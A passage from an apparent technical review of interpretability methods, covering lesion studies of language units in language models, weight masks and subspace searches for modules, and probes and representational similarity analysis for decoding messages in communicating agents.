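None of these experiments isolates message processing. The agents studied by Jiang and by Zhang and their colleagues observe each other's positions directly and have no channel for messages, so the lesions test how agents use information about a partner in general. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learn whom to communicate with and what to send, and that develop units encoding their partners' locations. Those units would be good candidates for a lesion. If removing them impaired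 the use of locations learned from messages but not of locations the agent could see, the units would be specific to information from messages. If both were impaired, the units would track partners regardless of how the agent learned their locations.

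## The search for language units in language models

Researchers have used lesions to look for a dedicated subsystem in language models, and the dispute over their findings is unusually well documented. It shows how much the conclusions depend on the controls. The models are single networks that process text, so these experiments are not evidence about agents that signal to each other, but a search for message units would face the same problems.

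### A localiser from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the human language network with a *localiser*, a short experiment that compares the brain's responses to two kinds of stimulus. A person in a scanner reads sentences and strings of made-up words, and the areas that respond more to the sentences count as the language network. Damage confined to these areas impairs language but leaves arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

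AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this contrast to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every block. Each entry of the stream at each block counts as one unit, so a model with 32 blocks and 4,096 entries has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by Welch's t-statistic:

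$$t=\frac{\bar a_S-\bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240+s_N^2/240}}$$

Here $\bar a_S$ and $\bar a_N$ are the average sizes of the unit's activation on sentences and non-words, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. The 1 percent of units with the highest values became the model's "language network".

The researchers then set these units to zero in ten of the models and tested those models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test grammar, and GLUE, which tests broader understanding. For comparison, they also removed three random sets of the same size, drawn from the remaining units. Averaged over the ten models and three benchmarks, removing the language units lowered the score from 73.3 to 44.8, while removing random units lowered it only to 70.9. Removing 0.125 percent of the units, about 164 in the example above, lowered the score by 12 points if they were language units and by 0.3 points if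 they were random.

Without their language units, three of the models fell to within two points of the 50 percent expected from guessing on BLiMP, where a model has to prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair. When Mistral-7B had to continue "The quick brown fox", it repeated the word "fool" without its language units but finished the sentence correctly after a random lesion.

These results are evidence that the model needs its language units for language, but the evidence that it uses them only for language is much weaker. The units responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences, but a weaker response doesn't show that the model can do those tasks without them. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails every task presented in words. Since a text-only model receives all its tasks this way, it is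 very hard to use this lesion to test whether the model can lose language and keep its ability to reason, as humans can.

### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues argue that the results might have nothing to do with language. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and they say a method that looks for differences in activation is likely to pick these outliers. Merely rounding the outliers' values can make a model fail badly, so setting them to zero would ruin its language along with everything else.

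The formula for $t$ supports only part of this objection. Suppose one unit averages 100 on sentences and 98 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 1.00 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Both have a $t$ of about 11, because the formula divides out the scale, so the first unit's larger activations don't raise its $t$. But the formula doesn't exclude that unit either, and setting it to zero changes the residual stream by about 100, compared with about 1 for the second unit. Even a tiny difference between sentences and non-words would put an outlier in the language network if the difference were reliable.

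Comparison with random units can't rule this out, because a random set will usually miss most of the outliers if there are only a few. In Gemma-2B, removing a random 0.5 percent of the units lowered scores by less than 1 point, but removing a random 1 percent lowered them by more than 9. Some of the larger sets may have included outliers that the whole model depends on, though the scores alone can't confirm this. A better control would remove random units whose activations are as large as those of the language units.

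A lesion can also make a model's predictions worse than uniform guessing. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, set to zero the 1 percent of weights that mattered most across several languages. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next piece of text. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. If the model had given equal probability to each of the roughly 150,000 entries in its vocabulary, its perplexity would have been only about 150,000. The damaged model was confidently wrong, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Lesions to the weights for a single language did much less damage.

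### Units for grammar

The closest thing to a reply is *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author, Greta Tuckute, with the original work. It replaced the contrast between sentences and non-words with a much narrower one, between grammatical sentences and slightly different ungrammatical ones. The sentence pairs came from BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, with 1,000 pairs per phenomenon. In each of seven models, the researchers selected the 1 percent of units that best distinguished the two versions for each phenomenon.

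They ran a control, partly to check whether the method was just selecting outliers, meaning units with unusually large or variable activations. They took only the grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and selected units as before. If the method were just selecting outliers, two halves of this data should give similar sets of units. The sets overlapped by only 1.03 percent, about what chance would produce, compared with 63 to 95 percent with the real labels, depending on the phenomenon.

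This shows that the real labels drove the selection, but the selected units could still have unusually large activations, since an outlier that reliably responds to grammatical errors would also pass the test. The lesions provide better evidence on that point. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for random units. Replacing activations with their averages, which leaves an outlier close to its usual value, also did more damage when applied to the selected units than to random ones.

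Losses varied widely between models around this average. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, but the other five lost 3.9 on average, and DeepSeek lost 0.76. There was also no significant relationship between how consistently a phenomenon recruited the same units and how much damage removing them did, so consistent selectivity was a poor guide to whether the units were necessary.

Removing the units found with the narrower contrast also did less damage. Both studies tested the same version of Mistral-7B, which lost 21.6 points on BLiMP without its language units but 12.7 without the units for the phenomenon being tested. The broader set may include units that serve grammar in general, or units that the model needs for everything. No unit in any of the seven models was among the top 1 percent for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a single set of units for grammar. Hanna and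 colleagues compared circuits instead of selective units, and also found little overlap between the circuits for different grammatical tasks.

### Least-active units as a control

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used localisers for two other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, they contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, they contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Only three of ten models gave the expected result for reasoning, and only four of ten for theory of mind. In Phi-3.5, removing the reasoning units lowered the average score on a mathematics test from 40.3 to 32.1 percent, while removing random units did not lower it. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, each kind of removal lowered the score by about 2 points.

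A follow-up by some of the same researchers undermined even these partial results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used the same two localisers on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They compared the damage from removing the most active 1 percent of units with the damage from removing each of two controls, 15 random sets and the least active 1 percent. Removing the most active units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On the mathematics test, removing the *least* active units did significantly more damage than removing either the most active or random ones.

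They also swapped the localisers and found that removing the arithmetic units reduced performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. A comparison with random units alone could not have shown this, because it doesn't test units chosen for a different ability.

The controls may not explain the whole difference from the earlier study. Jamaa and colleagues required models to write out their answers, whereas the earlier study took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. They also tested for an effect across all models together, which could hide specialisation in a few of them. They did not repeat the contrast between sentences and non-words, so they did not retest the original language result.

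Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, obtained a more favourable result for theory of mind with far more material. They generated 100 new stories or dialogues for each condition, 1,400 in total, and used them in eight localisers on 20 models. As controls, they used the units whose activity differed least between the two conditions. They asked whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics, the understanding of what someone means in context, and made six predictions about the effects of lesions. The table gives the estimated effects across all models and localisers, in log-odds, with 95 percent intervals.

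| Prediction after removing theory-of-mind units | Estimate | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind scores fall | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Yes |
| They fall more than after removing control units | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Yes |
| Pragmatics scores fall | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Yes |
| They fall more than after removing control units | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Yes |
| Scores on two general language benchmarks do not fall | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Yes |
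| Pragmatics falls more than general language | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | No |

Removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25, but removing the control units instead must have lowered them by about 0.19, which is most of the same drop. If a model started at 70 percent accuracy, it would fall to about 64.5 percent without the selected units and about 66 percent without the control units. Without the control, a reader would attribute the whole drop to the loss of units specific to theory of mind.

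The fifth prediction tests exclusivity, and the evidence for it is weak. The interval for general language includes no damage, but it also includes more damage than the estimate for theory of mind. The failure of the sixth prediction confirms this weakness, because the study could not show that the lesion harmed pragmatics more than it harmed general language. A control task for an agent needs enough trials to show that performance stayed the same, which a wide interval around zero doesn't show.

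Results also varied between localisers. The one built from judgements about what speakers intend is the closest to communication, but lesioning the units it found did not do credibly more damage than lesioning control units. In selected models, lesions based on the belief localisers affected theory of mind and the ability to track objects in a text by similar amounts, so the shared units might serve a more general kind of tracking.

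### Ranking units by effect instead of activity

A ranking by activity can favour units that respond strongly but have little effect on the model's output. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested how much this affects the search for units specialised in Chinese or English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much changing a neuron would change the model's error. They then set the top neurons for one language to zero and measured the increase in error on 44 sentences in each language.

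Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models. Removing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a double dissociation. When Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons in nine of the models by the difference in their activity between languages, Chinese neurons were selective in seven models, and English neurons were also selective in seven. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, though by this count the two languages are equal.

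The original asymmetry may arise because Chinese is more fragile in these models. Suppose every lesion does extra damage $s$ to the language it targets, and any lesion harms Chinese by $f$ more than English. Removing the Chinese neurons would then harm Chinese more than English by $s+f$, and removing the English neurons would harm English more than Chinese by $s-f$. Adding these two scores gives $2s$, which does not depend on fragility. In Llama-3.1-70B, the scores were 8.8 and −4.2, which add up to 4.6. Under these assumptions, $s$ is 2.3 and $f$ is 6.5, so most of the apparent specialisation for Chinese would be due to fragility. The sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, which is better evidence that some specialisation exists than the Chinese result alone.

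*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports much cleaner dissociations, again with neurons chosen by their estimated effect. The study tests six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For every task, the researchers wrote pairs of inputs that differ slightly but have different correct answers, such as "the key" and "the keys" before a choice between "is" and "are". They selected the 0.1 percent of neurons with the greatest estimated effect on the model's choice between the two answers. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from the other input in the pair, and tested the model on each of the other tasks.

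| Neurons chosen for a task in | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

After a language lesion, the models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly. A lesion to the neurons for physical reasoning left their sentences well formed but led them to wrong conclusions. The sentence localiser could not produce this kind of double dissociation.

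The gentler replacement doesn't seem to be the main reason, because setting the neurons to zero gave similar results. How the neurons were selected probably matters more. A neuron that the model needs to read any sentence may have nearly the same activation for "the key" and "the keys", so the method estimates that it has little effect on the choice and doesn't select it. The models could also still read the reasoning tasks, which were written in English. So the language neurons in this study are specialised for tasks such as choosing the right grammatical form, while AlKhamissi and colleagues removed units that a model needs in order to use text at all. The two studies also differ in model size and in what counts as a unit, so no single factor explains the different outcomes.

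### A localiser for message units

A localiser for the foraging agent could contrast its partner's messages in their original order with the same messages shuffled, while replaying identical views and positions. This would find units that respond to messages that fit the situation, as the sentence localiser finds units that respond to meaningful text. The experimenter should repeat the selection with random labels, and compare the chosen units with others whose activations are equally large. Ranking units by their estimated effect on the agent's next move would provide a second list of candidates. If ablating the units on each list led to different conclusions, the claim to have found a message module would depend on the method, as it did for Chinese and English.

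The experimenter could score each lesion on the four tests of receiving, seeing a cue, sending and acting, to distinguish interpreting messages from producing them. None of the lesions in language models separated these two abilities, and doing so would be hard because a language model reads text and predicts its continuation in the same pass.

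## Modules that are not groups of neurons

The searches for language units mostly ranked whole units or neurons, which can miss a module whose units also take part in other tasks. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) compares units to wires. The weights do the computing, and two tasks may send different signals along the same wire. In an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, the current input and the stored state can operate the same gate through different weights. Similarly, the forager's hidden units receive the view through one set of weights and the partner's message through another.

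### Two variables in two units

Suppose an agent has to remember its own state $s$ and its partner's message $m$. The two are independent, each is +1 or −1, and two hidden units store them as

$$h_1=\frac{s-m}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{s+m}{\sqrt2}$$

Each unit varies equally with both variables, so its fractional task variance is 0. Lesions don't separate the variables either. If we set $h_1$ to zero, the agent can use only $s+m$. The sum reveals both values when they are equal, but it is 0 when they differ, so the agent has to guess. Its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent for both the state and the message, and removing $h_2$ has the same effect.

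Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the variables:

$$z_1=\frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2}=s,\qquad z_2=\frac{h_2-h_1}{\sqrt2}=m$$

Setting $z_2$ to zero and rotating back gives both units the value $s/\sqrt2$. The agent still recovers its own state perfectly, but its accuracy on the message falls to chance. Each variable therefore has its own module, which is a direction in the joint activity of the two units.

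Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a similar example with a 20-degree rotation. Their network has two hidden units and outputs a positive number only if both of its inputs are 1. For the inputs (0, 1), the output is −1.2. If the first hidden unit stored the first input, setting that unit to its value for (1, 1) should make the output positive, but the output only rises to −0.26. If the hidden units' values are first rotated back by 20 degrees, the same swap does make the output positive.

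Their method, *distributed alignment search*, finds such rotations by gradient descent. It runs the network on two inputs, rotates both hidden states, swaps some coordinates and rotates back. It then adjusts the rotation until the output matches what a hypothesised algorithm would produce after the same swap. In a language model, this search found a subspace that, on closer analysis, stored the identities of two words. It had first seemed to store whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

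### Learning a mask for one subtask

Csordás and colleagues looked for modules among the weights. They trained a network on a whole task, froze it, and then learned which weights it needed for one subtask. Each weight $w_i$ has a number $l_i$ that sets the probability of keeping it, $\sigma(l_i)=1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at about 0.9. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 for each weight, and compute $s_i=\sigma\big(l_i-\log(\log U_1/\log U_2)\big)$.
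2. Set $b_i$ to 1 if $s_i>0.5$ and to 0 otherwise, and run the network on the subtask with the weights $w_ib_i$. The probability that $b_i=1$ is exactly $\sigma(l_i)$.
3. Add the penalty $\alpha\sum_i l_i$ to the loss, so that weights the subtask doesn't need tend to disappear.
4. Adjust the $l_i$ by gradient descent. Rounding $s_i$ to 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so this step uses the gradient of $s_i$ instead.

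Once trained, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. The mask is binary because a mask of arbitrary numbers could rescale the weights and make the network compute something new. If the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, is too low, the mask keeps unnecessary weights and two subtasks seem to share more than they do, and if it is too high, the mask removes weights that the subtask needs. Csordás and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using a mask for the whole task, raising it until accuracy began to fall and then lowering it slightly.

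A mask for subtask A shows which weights are enough to perform A. To find out whether subtask B needs any of them, the experimenter inverts the mask, which removes A's weights and keeps the rest, and tests the network on both subtasks. If the weights are exclusive to A, the network fails only at A.

### Specialised weights that the network does not reuse

Csordás and colleagues applied this test to arithmetic modulo 100, where guessing is right 1 percent of the time. In one task, the network added or multiplied two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. In the other, it performed two additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own inputs and outputs.

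| Network | Subtasks A and B | Accuracy on A and B without A's weights | Accuracy on A and B without B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | $a+b$ and $c+d$ | 20% and 94% | 92% and 21% |
| LSTM | $a+b$ and $c+d$ | 2% and 100% | 99% and 2% |
| Feedforward | Addition and multiplication | 13% and 69% | 20% and 17% |
| LSTM | Addition and multiplication | 2% and 6% | 1% and 2% |

Addition and multiplication used partly different weights, especially in the hidden layers, but they shared too many for the inverted masks to separate them. Multiplication also needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing its weights left little of the network. The two additions separated almost completely, although they are the same function and could have shared one set of hidden weights.

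The method can detect sharing where it exists. When Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one addition to the other, making the two indistinguishable within the hidden layers, the masks overlapped almost perfectly in those layers. They conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are.

The forager also receives messages and visual input through different weights, so it might learn separately to walk in a given direction in response to a message and in response to what it sees. The weights it learns for messages could then meet all three conditions for a dedicated component, even though the weights for vision do the same thing. An agent might similarly learn one code for sending messages and another for reading them.

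Network size also affects sharing. Csordás and colleagues found that networks with too little capacity shared more weights between tasks, while Béna and Goodman found that modules specialised more when resources were scarce. Duplication could explain both results, though they seem to conflict. A network with spare capacity can learn both digits in each module, making the modules less specialised, while also using separate weights for each task, so that its weights are more specialised. A large agent could therefore have weights used only for messages but no group of units used only for them.

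Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to remove the weights that image classifiers needed only for the tenth. Accuracy on the excluded class fell by 40 to 60 percent in a small convolutional network and by almost 100 percent for some classes in a much deeper one, while the other classes lost little. Hod and colleagues had found hardly any clusters of neurons specific to a class, so the weights seem to be more specialised than the neurons. The masks may exaggerate this, however, because their training data contains no examples of the excluded class. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the network less likely to give that answer, even if this removes weights that the other classes could use. Training a mask only on an agent's silent steps could suppress speech in the same way.

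The masks can also miss weights that could perform a subtask, because each mask identifies only one sufficient set. In the double-addition task, Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask only in the hidden layers and left the input and output layers intact. The networks still scored around 90 percent on both additions, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed.

*Break It Down* reports that pruning also finds subnetworks for parts of a task in larger vision and language models, and that removing one often leaves the others working.

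### Working subnetworks in random weights

A mask that deletes some of a network's weights can make even an untrained network perform a task. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that a random network recognises handwritten digits about 10 percent of the time, which is chance, but does far better with a well-chosen mask. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that the earlier paper's learned masks reached 65.4 percent on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and that its own method matched the accuracy of a trained network. *Slot Machines* (2021) reports that a random ResNet-50 contains subnetworks that perform as well on ImageNet as a smaller, trained ResNet-34. If a search can find a digit classifier in random weights, it could also find a "message reader" in an agent that never learned to read messages.

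Csordás and colleagues tested whether a finished mask had selected part of the network's existing computation or assembled a new one. They applied the mask to only half of the layers, which should still work with the unmasked layers if the computation already existed, but not if it was new. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a very large network on the double-addition task with its early layers masked, though accuracy fell only slightly in a smaller version of that network.

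It would also help to train one mask on an untrained copy of the agent and another on an agent whose partner had always sent random messages. If these masked agents interpret messages as well as the masked original does, then the ability that the experimenter attributes to the agent's training comes from fitting the mask.

### Three families of subspaces

Weight masks can also fail to isolate a module. Suppose the two units $h_1$ and $h_2$ each keep their value over time through one recurrent weight. Each weight carries both the message and the state, so no mask over the weights can delete the message and keep the state, although rotating the coordinates first makes this possible.

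Saha and colleagues search for such directions with a matrix $Q$ that turns the hidden state $h$ into new coordinates, $z=Qh$. They divide these into a block $z_A$ for task A, a block $z_B$ for task B, and a residual block for everything else. $Q$ comes from one of three families, each of which includes the one before:

- A *permutation* only reorders the units, so each block is a group of neurons.
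- An *orthogonal* matrix rotates the axes and preserves all lengths and angles.
- An *invertible* matrix can also stretch and shear. Saha and colleagues limit its *condition number*, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, so that it can't magnify tiny differences without limit.

The third family, invertible matrices, is needed when a network stores two variables along directions that are not at right angles, because no rotation can align a separate axis with each direction. The most restricted family that separates the tasks shows how the network has arranged them.

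For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train $Q$ together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, which have to produce the correct output for each task from its own block:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}\big(f_A(z_A),y^A\big)+\mathcal L_{\text{task}}\big(f_B(z_B),y^B\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}$$

Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the correct outputs and $\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps $Q$ in its family. This objective rewards blocks that contain enough information for a task, whether or not the network uses it. To test use, the researchers run the whole network on new trials. At every time step they apply $Q$, set one block to zero, return to the original coordinates with $Q^{-1}$, and let the network continue. They summarise the damage in a *double dissociation index*:

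$$\text{DDI}=\max\big(0,\;\min(t_A,t_B)-\max(c_A,c_B)\big)$$

Here $t_A$ is the drop in task A's accuracy after removing task A's block, and $c_A$ is the drop after removing task B's block. The terms $t_B$ and $c_B$ are the corresponding drops for task B, after removing its own block and task A's block respectively. The index is positive only if the smaller of $t_A$ and $t_B$ exceeds the larger of $c_A$ and $c_B$.

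### Separate tasks in mixed neurons

Saha and colleagues compared two of the tasks that Yang and colleagues had used to train recurrent networks. One task requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

| Search | DDI, softplus units | DDI, tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
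| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even a learned permutation scored only 0.08, so choosing better neurons would not have helped much. The tasks were still separable along directions that involved many neurons. An experimenter who lesioned only neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network had no modules for these tasks. In softplus networks, invertible matrices scored slightly lower than rotations, which must be due to imperfect training, since every rotation is also an invertible matrix.

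In a second experiment, tanh networks saw noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a context signal told them which to report. Permutations and rotations gave an index near zero for blocks of every size tested, from 2 to 50 dimensions. Invertible matrices with 15 dimensions per block gave 0.277. The average accuracies from one set of these lesions were:

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
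|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual block | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger side effect is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. This result is stronger than it looks because the network chooses between two answers. Losing either ability completely would lower accuracy only to 50 percent, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37. Indices from tasks with different chance levels are therefore not comparable. Both abilities also depended on the residual block, so the two modules did not account for the whole computation.

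For comparison, Saha and colleagues found the single directions that best predicted the strength of the motion and colour evidence. These accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in the evidence, but removing any one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues separated image content from artistic style in vision models, and syntax from meaning in language models. They trained $Q$ to bring together examples that shared one property but differed in the other, then checked whether nearest neighbours in each block shared that block's property. In the vision transformer Swin-Base, an image's neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content block. With a permutation, the ratio was only 1.1. In the abstract, Saha and colleagues describe these results as dissociations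 under ablation, but in the paper and its appendices they report lesions only for recurrent networks. The vision and language results show how the models arrange information, but not whether they need each block for a particular ability. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as a next step.

### Whether the search creates the separation

A flexible enough search can find almost any structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a proof that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if the experimenter can translate between them in any way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports experiments in which nonlinear maps achieved near-perfect alignment between models and algorithms, even when the models could not do the task.

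Saha and colleagues use only linear maps, but their procedure still favours separation. During training, they repeatedly estimate how selective the blocks are and keep the version with the best estimate. They address the objection with several controls:

- For each of ten motion-and-colour networks, they tried 100 random matrices with the same amounts of stretching as the learned one. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned matrices.
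- They trained new matrices after shuffling the correct answers, which gave 0.010.
- They tried to separate tasks that share their main computation, such as choosing the stronger of two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The index never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings.

These results make it unlikely that the linear map alone creates the double dissociations. But searching for subspaces by swapping values can fail in another way. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a swap can connect a direction that only carries information with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

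Suppose a forager ignores its partner. One unit copies the message as −1 or +1 but has no outgoing weights. The forager turns left when a second unit is negative and right when that unit is positive, and the second unit is currently −0.5. The message is −1, and an experimenter replaces the activity along the diagonal direction between the two units with activity from an episode in which the message was +1. The swap adds 1 to both units. The second becomes +0.5 and the forager turns right, as if it had obeyed the message.

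Sutter and colleagues used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found such *parasite features* in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends testing whether a map generalises beyond its training data. This catches maps that have memorised their examples, but new trials alone would not expose an error like the false result in the forager, because the idle unit copies messages just as reliably in new episodes.

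Lesions are less likely to mislead in this example, because a forager that ignores messages has no ability to follow them that a lesion could remove. Removing the idle unit alone changes nothing. But a lesion along the diagonal would still disturb the agent's movement, so the experimenter also needs a task without messages to show whether the damage is specific to following messages.

### Looking for a message subspace

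Whether this method can find a message subspace depends on the tasks compared. If the experimenter compared following a message with walking to visible food, the first task would include most of the second. Removing the part that controls walking would impair both, and the double dissociation index could be near zero even if a separate part interpreted messages. The motion-and-colour task is a better model. An agent could receive a message naming one direction and a brief visual cue pointing in an independently chosen direction, with a signal indicating which to follow. Following either one would then require the same memory and movements.

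The experimenter would record the hidden state at the step when the message arrives and train $Q$ so that one block predicts the named direction and another predicts the cued one. It makes sense to try permutations first, then rotations, and to use general invertible matrices only if both fail. The lesions should be tested on new episodes, including some in parts of the grid that were not used in the search. Shuffled messages and random matrices that stretch the hidden state as much as $Q$ does would give the chance level. Applying the method to an agent whose training partner sent random messages would show what it reports when there is no message module to find.

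Swapping the message block between episodes would also test its content. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to do this kind of test in recurrent networks. The method learns a rotation of the hidden state, swaps part of the rotated state at individual time steps, and counts how often the network's later outputs match the predictions on held-out swaps. If an experimenter gave the forager the message block from an episode in which its partner signalled "north", the forager should go north when following messages and be unaffected when following the cue.

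To study speaking, the experimenter would train a separate block to predict the outgoing message and compare it with the block for incoming messages. If removing either block impaired both sending and receiving, the agent would probably be using a shared code. A small angle between the two blocks would be weaker evidence, since two directions can lie close together in the hidden state even if later weights use only one of them.

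## Decoding referents and message content from hidden states

The search for a message subspace relies on readouts that predict a message's content from the hidden state. A readout that only observes the agent is called a *probe*, or *diagnostic classifier*. It tests whether a component carries message content, one of the three conditions for a dedicated component. A probe can't show whether the agent uses that content, because it doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

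### Training a probe

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the forager's hidden state holds the direction of some food that only its partner can see. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the trained agent with its trained partner through many episodes, and save the hidden state $h$ at a chosen step, such as the one at which the message arrives.
2. Label each saved state with the property of interest. For a speaker, this might be the referent or one of its attributes, such as colour. For a listener, it should be something that only the partner observes, such as the direction of the food.
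3. Set some whole episodes aside for testing. Hidden states at neighbouring steps are often nearly identical, so if one episode supplied both training and test cases, the probe could succeed by recognising the episode.
4. Train a classifier on the remaining episodes while keeping the agent's weights fixed. A linear probe gives label $k$ the probability $p(k\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)_k$, and training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels more probable.
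5. Measure the probe's accuracy on the test episodes.

The probe should be simple, because a complex one can compute the property on its own. For example, suppose two hidden units store the agent's own state and its partner's message, each as +1 or −1. A linear probe can't reliably determine whether the two values are equal, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The second probe's success wouldn't show that the agent compares them.

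### Baselines for a probe's accuracy

The accuracies below are invented for a task in which the food is equally likely to be in any of four directions and the partner's message is informative at one step and random afterwards.

| What the probe reads | When the message arrives | Five steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Trained listener | 92% | 88% |
| Trained listener, one step before the message | 40% | – |
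| The listener's view and position only | 40% | 44% |
| Untrained listener, given the same inputs | 90% | 46% |
| Trained listener, with shuffled labels | 25% | 25% |

Probe accuracy rises from 40 to 92 percent when the message arrives, so the message brings new information. The 40 percent before the message reflects what the agent can already see, since a probe does just as well when given the agent's view and position instead of the network's hidden states.

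But the untrained listener scores 90 percent when the message arrives. Its random weights turn each of the four possible messages into a different pattern of activity, and the probe learns which pattern goes with which direction. The high score therefore comes from the partner's code, not from anything the listener has learned. Five steps later, the untrained listener has lost almost all of the message while the trained one still holds it, which is evidence that the network learned to remember it through training. For a fair comparison, the untrained listener must receive the trained listener's recorded views and messages, because its own moves would take it to different places.

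With shuffled labels, a probe should do no better than chance on new episodes. A higher score would point to a mistake in the procedure, such as using steps from the same episode for both training and testing.

The raw input is a particularly important baseline for a speaker because the speaker sees the referent directly. A probe that decodes the referent from the speaker's hidden state may have found only a copy of the input.

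### Comparing two agents' representations

A probe needs labels, but an experimenter may not know which properties the agents communicate about. *Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, needs only a set of items to show both networks. If $r_a(i)$ is the activity of network $a$ for item $i$, the analysis first computes the cosine similarity of every pair of items in each network, and then correlates the two lists of similarities by rank:

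$$s_a(i,j)=\frac{r_a(i)\cdot r_a(j)}{\lVert r_a(i)\rVert\,\lVert r_a(j)\rVert},\qquad \mathrm{RSA}=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}(s_1,s_2)$$

A score of 1 means that both networks rank the pairs in the same order of similarity. The networks can differ in size because the analysis compares only similarities. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers call the score *topographic similarity* when one of the two sets consists of the messages themselves.

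The test in which agents communicated about random noise comes from *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), which also used RSA to compare the agents' representations with each other and with their input. A pretrained image classifier first turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers that reflected what kind of object it showed, and each agent then converted these numbers into its own representation. In one game, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, the listener saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, to encourage the agents to communicate about kinds. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of agents on each game and counted a pair as successful if it earned at least 80 percent of the possible reward.

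| Game | Pairs | Speaker and listener | Speaker and input | Listener and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

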